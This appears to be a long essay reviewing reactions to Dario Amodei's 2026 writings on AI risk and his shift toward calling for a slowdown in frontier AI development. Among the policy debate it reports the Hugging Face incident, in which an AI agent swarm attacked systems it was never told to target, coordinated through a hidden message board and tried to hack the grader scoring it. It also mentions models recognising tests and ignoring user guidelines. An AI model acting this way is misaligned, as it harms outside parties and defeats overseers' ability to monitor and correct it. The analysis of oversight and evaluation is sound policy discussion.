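Amodei calls AI's commercial value a trap because such a large prize makes restraint very difficult. Quartz, a business news site, agreed and added that he was "standing in it, collecting revenue". Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not be 'Mature' Enough for Advanced AI* was blunter: "You don't have to build the doom machine!" It contrasted Amodei's fear of AI-enabled authoritarianism with Anthropic's offer of Claude to the Trump administration for a dollar a year.

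Others suspected that the warning was self-serving. Victor Tangermann, in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization*, wrote that AI leaders gain by frightening investors and then offering their own products as the remedy. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* called the essay "a pitch deck too" and noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation 17 days later. In June, when Amodei published new proposals for regulation, Kate Aronoff's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* extended the criticism to his policies, portraying him as a chief executive like any other, who wants to write his own rules.

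The funding round is weak evidence that the essay was a sales pitch. The warning did not drive investors away, but the company was already worth about $350 billion, according to John Herrman's column *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026). Kahn offered the more generous explanation that Amodei could be sincere and still be advertising, because many of the measures that make Claude safer also make it more reliable and easier to control, which business customers want. Kahn noticed how often Amodei mentions Claude's constitution, which sets Anthropic's models apart from its rivals'.

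Some passages are poor advertising for Anthropic, since Amodei warns that AI companies could brainwash their users and says he would consider a tax aimed specifically at those companies. But he also reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during a year in which it spoke up for regulation, so candour has not cost the company much money. His interests matter most where outsiders cannot check his claims, such as his impressions of how fast progress inside Anthropic is going, and much less where he cites published experiments.

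Even if Amodei's warning is sincere, it leaves open why he builds the technology. Frazier quotes Anthropic's answer, which calls the company "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The bet can succeed only if others are ready to build powerful AI almost as soon and Anthropic's presence makes the result safer. Amodei can point to rivals that have adopted parts of Anthropic's training method, and to others that now filter out help with biological weapons. But he also says that commercial competition makes it harder to concentrate on autonomy risk, and Anthropic is a formidable competitor. None of these writers tried to measure which effect is larger.

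Each leading developer can truthfully say that the others would continue without it. If they all act on that belief, together they bring about the continued development that each calls inevitable. A joint halt would prevent this, but Amodei's case against one relies on his claim that autocracies would never agree.

### Whether rivals would stop

Stewart thought that claim was too hasty. He said nobody could control AI if it could be made from water, but it needs chips that are extremely difficult to manufacture. Proposals for an international pause therefore focus on computing power. MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty, and Stewart wanted Amodei to engage with such work instead of dismissing the idea.

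In a footnote to his essay, Amodei describes export controls on chips as simple and says they "appear to mostly just work", which gives Stewart's position some support. But a treaty would be harder to enforce, because a mutual pause would probably require each country to let the other check its data centres, whereas the United States doesn't need China's consent to stop selling it chips.

Controlling chips would also slow AI without stopping it, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. Suppose, for illustration, that extra computing power and better methods each triple AI's effective resources every year, a ninefold gain. If a treaty froze computing power, the gain would fall to threefold, and five years of progress would take ten. Shapira would have welcomed such a delay. He accepted that humanity may not be able to hold back AI forever, any more than it could have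 held back fire, but he thought it mattered whether AI arrived in two years or in ten or twenty, because safety research might catch up.

Stewart also turned one of Amodei's phrases against him, arguing that pessimism about a pause can be self-fulfilling too, because convincing the world that coordination is impossible gives each side a reason to press ahead. Mowshowitz supports export controls but disliked what he called an "aggressively adversarial framing". Chinese officials who read that democracies should "comfortably beat the autocracies" might well conclude that they should hurry. Mowshowitz also remarked that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others was presumably the United States.

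In Amodei's defence, rival governments would want AI for its economic and military value regardless of what an American executive wrote. A democracy that slowed down before negotiating could lose its lead and gain nothing. But Amodei argues from incentives and Stewart from what inspectors could enforce, and neither argument shows how Beijing would respond to a serious offer. Stewart admitted that talks might very well fail and claimed only that they were worth attempting. These arguments justify calling a treaty difficult, but not "fundamentally untenable", Amodei's stronger phrase.

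### Too much power, too soon

Some readers doubted the premise that powerful AI is near. Kahn read the essay as predicting AI as capable as all humans within two years. Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei says only that this could happen. Mowshowitz himself gave it less than a 10% chance by the end of 2027, which he thought was enough to justify preparing. Amodei's record as a forecaster is mixed. According to Kahn, Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%. Amodei had judged the technology well but overestimated how quickly other companies would adopt it.

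A short unsigned note, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, treated Amodei's definition of powerful AI as a checklist. It credited AI with superhuman speed in some domains and good progress in using digital tools. It described three properties as remaining "significant obstacles": surpassing the best humans in most fields, working alone for long periods, and coordinating many copies. It also listed abilities that Amodei leaves out, including robust generalisation (coping with situations unlike those in training).

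Amodei notes in the essay that since he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, models have become able to work on their own through tasks that take people several hours. But METR's four-hour result was the task length at which a model succeeded only 50% of the time, and powerful AI, as he defines it, could also do tasks that take days or weeks.

Tax Research UK, a blog on economics and politics, questioned whether AI can make judgements at all. It argued that AI optimises simple goals that people specify in advance, while human judgement weighs many things at once, including care for other people. If that is right, powerful AI is no safer, because Amodei's critics at MIRI fear, among other things, a system that pursues a badly chosen goal with great skill. One reader of the blog still could not see any extraordinary power in AI, and complained that Claude Code had ignored his written guidelines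 the day before. Such lapses are a reason to doubt that AI can work unsupervised, and are also small examples of the control problems that worry Amodei.

Frazier worried about how people would use the essay. He separated powerful AI from "Boring AI", meaning everything less capable, and thought Amodei let the distinction slip after the opening pages. A legislator who saw only excerpts might then regulate an ordinary product as though it were a country of geniuses.

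### Who is growing up

Several readers liked the metaphor. Tax Research UK called it well chosen, because adolescents gain strength before judgement. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* compared humanity to a teenager with the keys to a supercar.

Amodei writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" but does not say who is handing it over, although his own company is among those doing so. Gizmodo suggested that if humanity may not be mature enough for AI, a company should perhaps not offer it to almost anyone and then boast about its number of users. The word "humanity" also hides a division that Tax Research UK pointed out, between the few people who gain enormous leverage and the rest, who bear the consequences. A reckless driver at least shares the danger with passengers who usually chose to get in, but most people have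 had no say in whether companies build powerful AI.

Amodei recognizes this, since he counts AI companies among the possible abusers of power and asks for closer scrutiny of how they are run. But Herrman found him much less convincing on politics than on technology. In Herrman's view, Amodei writes confidently about what AI can and will do but offers "half-convinced shoulds and maybes" about how people should respond.

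Readers who accepted the metaphor disagreed about what adulthood would look like. Frazier thought a mature government would leave most AI alone and intervene only against proven risks from the most advanced systems. Tax Research UK wanted public computing infrastructure and democratic oversight, and insisted that the outcome is "politically chosen". Either programme could be called mature, so the metaphor gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

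The comparison with adolescence is also more comforting than the situation warrants. Most teenagers grow up. Their bodies and brains mature on their own, adults who were once teenagers look after them, and billions of earlier cases show what to expect. A rite of passage is even more reassuring, because elders who have been through it design the test and normally intend the young to pass. Humanity has no elders and no earlier case to study, and its institutions do not improve simply by getting older. The comparison also makes AI look more like a fact of nature than it is, since teenagers don't choose puberty but people do choose to build every data centre.

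Amodei concedes that humanity lacks the aliens' answer and may fail the test, but he trusts humanity to find the necessary strength "seemingly at the last minute". Mowshowitz compared this strategy to the careers of Inspector Clouseau, the Flash and Buffy the Vampire Slayer, fictional characters whose escapes are scripted.

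## From ruling out a slowdown to calling for one (June to December 2026)

In January Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing powerful AI "fundamentally untenable". In June he asked for a regulator that could block dangerous models, and in September he asked the whole industry to slow down.

### June: binding rules

Amodei had earlier asked governments for little more than transparency, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) explains why. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or act dangerously on its own, but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first, to gather evidence for stricter ones.

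By June, Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, had shown that the most advanced systems could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He thought biological risks might come next and serious autonomy risks might follow soon after. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thought governments' first steps were already at least a year late.

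Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Developers would have to submit their most advanced systems to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed. But he wanted faster approval for medicines and other products of AI-assisted research, so that the benefits would not lag behind the dangers. He still wanted democracies to form a coalition and keep chips from their adversaries, and wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

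Certification before release leaves a gap, because a company can train and run a dangerous model for months before it asks to release anything. An incident at OpenAI that summer showed how much this gap matters.

### The summer's events

In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter on automated AI research, the use of AI to develop better AI. They asked the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" it. They wanted the ability to slow down later, but were not yet asking anyone to do so. Fist and Khan recount in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that OpenAI and Anthropic both voiced support, and that on the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the industry might have to pace development.

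Then, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it discovered this only after the attack.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noted that Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon's posts spread online. The resignation may have affected the timing, but it probably does not explain the change of mind, since Anthropic had supported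 the employees' letter in July and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

### What Amodei proposed in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that he thought this process, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

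His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

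His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives an outside team, such as METR, lasting access like that of its own employees. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
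3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, and take seriously the problem of verifying them.

Anthropic committed at once to letting evaluators watch its training and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. This could close the gap that the June proposal left, because evaluators might notice a secret message board long before anyone applied to release a model. However, evaluators alone do not slow development, and a slowdown depends on agreements that Anthropic cannot make alone. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, called Anthropic's commitment the first time an AI laboratory had promised measures without waiting for the others, but judged the measures modest.

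Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time, since models then could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. He compared studying their dangers at that point to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, he wrote, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

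The argument works well for laboratory research but less well for law and diplomacy, which did not have to wait for more capable models. Governments could have spent those years learning how to inspect data centres or negotiating with China, and by June Amodei himself complained that they were too slow. He also wrote in September that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing, which was just as true in 2023.

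### January and September compared

| Question | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI | Untenable | Not proposed; training and technical progress continue |
| Slowing AI substantially | Untenable | Necessary, starting now |
| Source of extra time | A lead over China, gained by denying it chips | Agreed limits on the pace of progress |
| Rival companies | Industry standards and a common legal framework | The same, plus evaluators inside each company and limits on speed |
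| China | No way to persuade it to stop; agreement possible on narrow dangers | Attempt an agreement and work on verifying it |
| Grounds for stronger action | Would need stronger evidence of imminent danger | Faster progress and the Hugging Face incident |

Amodei withdrew the claim that nobody could slow AI by much. He still supported export controls and believed that a company acting alone can achieve little. In November he confirmed that he still thought stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

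The January essay allowed for a "slight moderation" of AI development, using the buffer created by chip export controls. By his own dates, Amodei was asking for a large slowdown in September, although pacing could be read as the same plan, since the year or two he hoped for is about as long as the lead he had expected from export controls. A delay of a given length slows the pace more when the danger is closer. If models would otherwise reach a critical level in six to twelve months, his estimate for the swarm that could seize the internet, a one-year delay would cut the average pace to between a third and a half of what it would have been, and a two-year delay would cut it to between a fifth and a third.

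The evidence is harder to compare. Critics had complained in January that Amodei never said how much evidence would be enough, and without a threshold, nobody can check whether the summer's events crossed one. He had also predicted one of those events in January, when he thought AI might be able to build its own successors within one or two years. Yet in a video interview accompanying CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, he admitted that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress. Apparently even someone who forecasts rapid change may not act on the forecast until he sees it come true, which is a reason to decide on thresholds in advance.

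### Agreement from rivals, objections from others

Altman replied within hours. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reported that he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right." Amodei had argued in January that commercial rivalry made restraint very difficult, so public agreement between competitors within a day was notable, though it required little of them. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea after President Trump attacked it. Trump said that pacing would give China an advantage, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

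Dave Karpf, a media scholar who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, objected to letting the industry supervise itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he wrote, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

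Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's most useful point was his reply that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that a company has broken a promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run, so for now evaluators rely mainly on publicity. Amodei's call for governments to make evaluators compulsory partly meets this objection, since a law could attach penalties.

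Anthropic's competitive position also complicates its proposal. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to give up commercial advantage. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead, so Anthropic could gain from an agreement that was also good for safety, and smaller rivals would have reason to ask who sets the limits.

Others criticized what Amodei wrote about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but found the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful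 enough to make those other factors irrelevant. Shultz accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.

Bauschard's last question exposes a tension. The more likely it is that nobody can control the most advanced AI, the less a country gains by building it first. Amodei has to answer that careful developers could control it given enough time, which is still a hope.

### What followed by early December

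Trump had rejected pacing, but on 29 September he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, and that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators of its own. A government accord can reach companies that would not follow Anthropic's example, but Karpf's objection about penalties also applies to this one because it is voluntary.

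There was also some progress with China. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged both governments to discuss pacing at their September talks. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline requires far less trust than an agreement to slow down, since neither side has to open its data centres to the other. IFP, an American policy institute, recommended that the two governments begin preparing verification measures, which any larger agreement would need.

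In November Amodei turned his plan into five principles for an American law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, and would pace the most advanced work more generally. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported both positions. He also reported Amodei's view that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. In January Amodei had treated such a lead as something export controls had yet to secure.

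Mowshowitz was less impressed by the strategy behind the proposals. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so the strategy speeds up progress without adding enough safety. Amodei had also admitted that a company in second place can pursue the same strategy with somewhat less influence, which weakens the case for being first.

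Speed limits also need a measure of progress. The easiest for governments would be the number of computing operations used to train a model, but this would miss any gains from better methods. Regulators would also have to measure what models can do, which is harder when models recognise that they are being tested.

In early December, Amodei moved a little closer to supporting a halt. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is somewhat inconsistent with his November statement that a pause was both undesirable and infeasible. If he would accept a verified worldwide freeze, his main objection is about enforcement, which inspectors and engineers can work on.

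### January's forecasts against the record

In January 2026, Amodei gave powerful AI a decent chance of arriving within one to two years, which meant January 2027 at the earliest. In June he called it likely if AI kept improving on trend for another year or two, a more confident forecast with dates about five months later. He credited AI with gains in mathematics, physics, biology and law similar to those in programming, and in November he wrote that it was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". But his definition of powerful AI also requires that it be able to work for long periods without supervision.

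Events so far partly match the forecast that AI would soon build its successors. In January AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and by June, according to Amodei, it was writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, including at Anthropic. That still falls short of one generation of models building the next by itself. These reports come from a chief executive describing his own industry, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to check them.

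Amodei had also set a goal for 2026 of training Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. The incidents he acknowledged in September show that Anthropic's models still misbehave, but "almost never" refers to frequency, so the incidents alone don't show whether the goal was met. A model that violated its constitution in one task out of a million would do so a thousand times in a billion tasks. Amodei did not say what rate would meet the goal.
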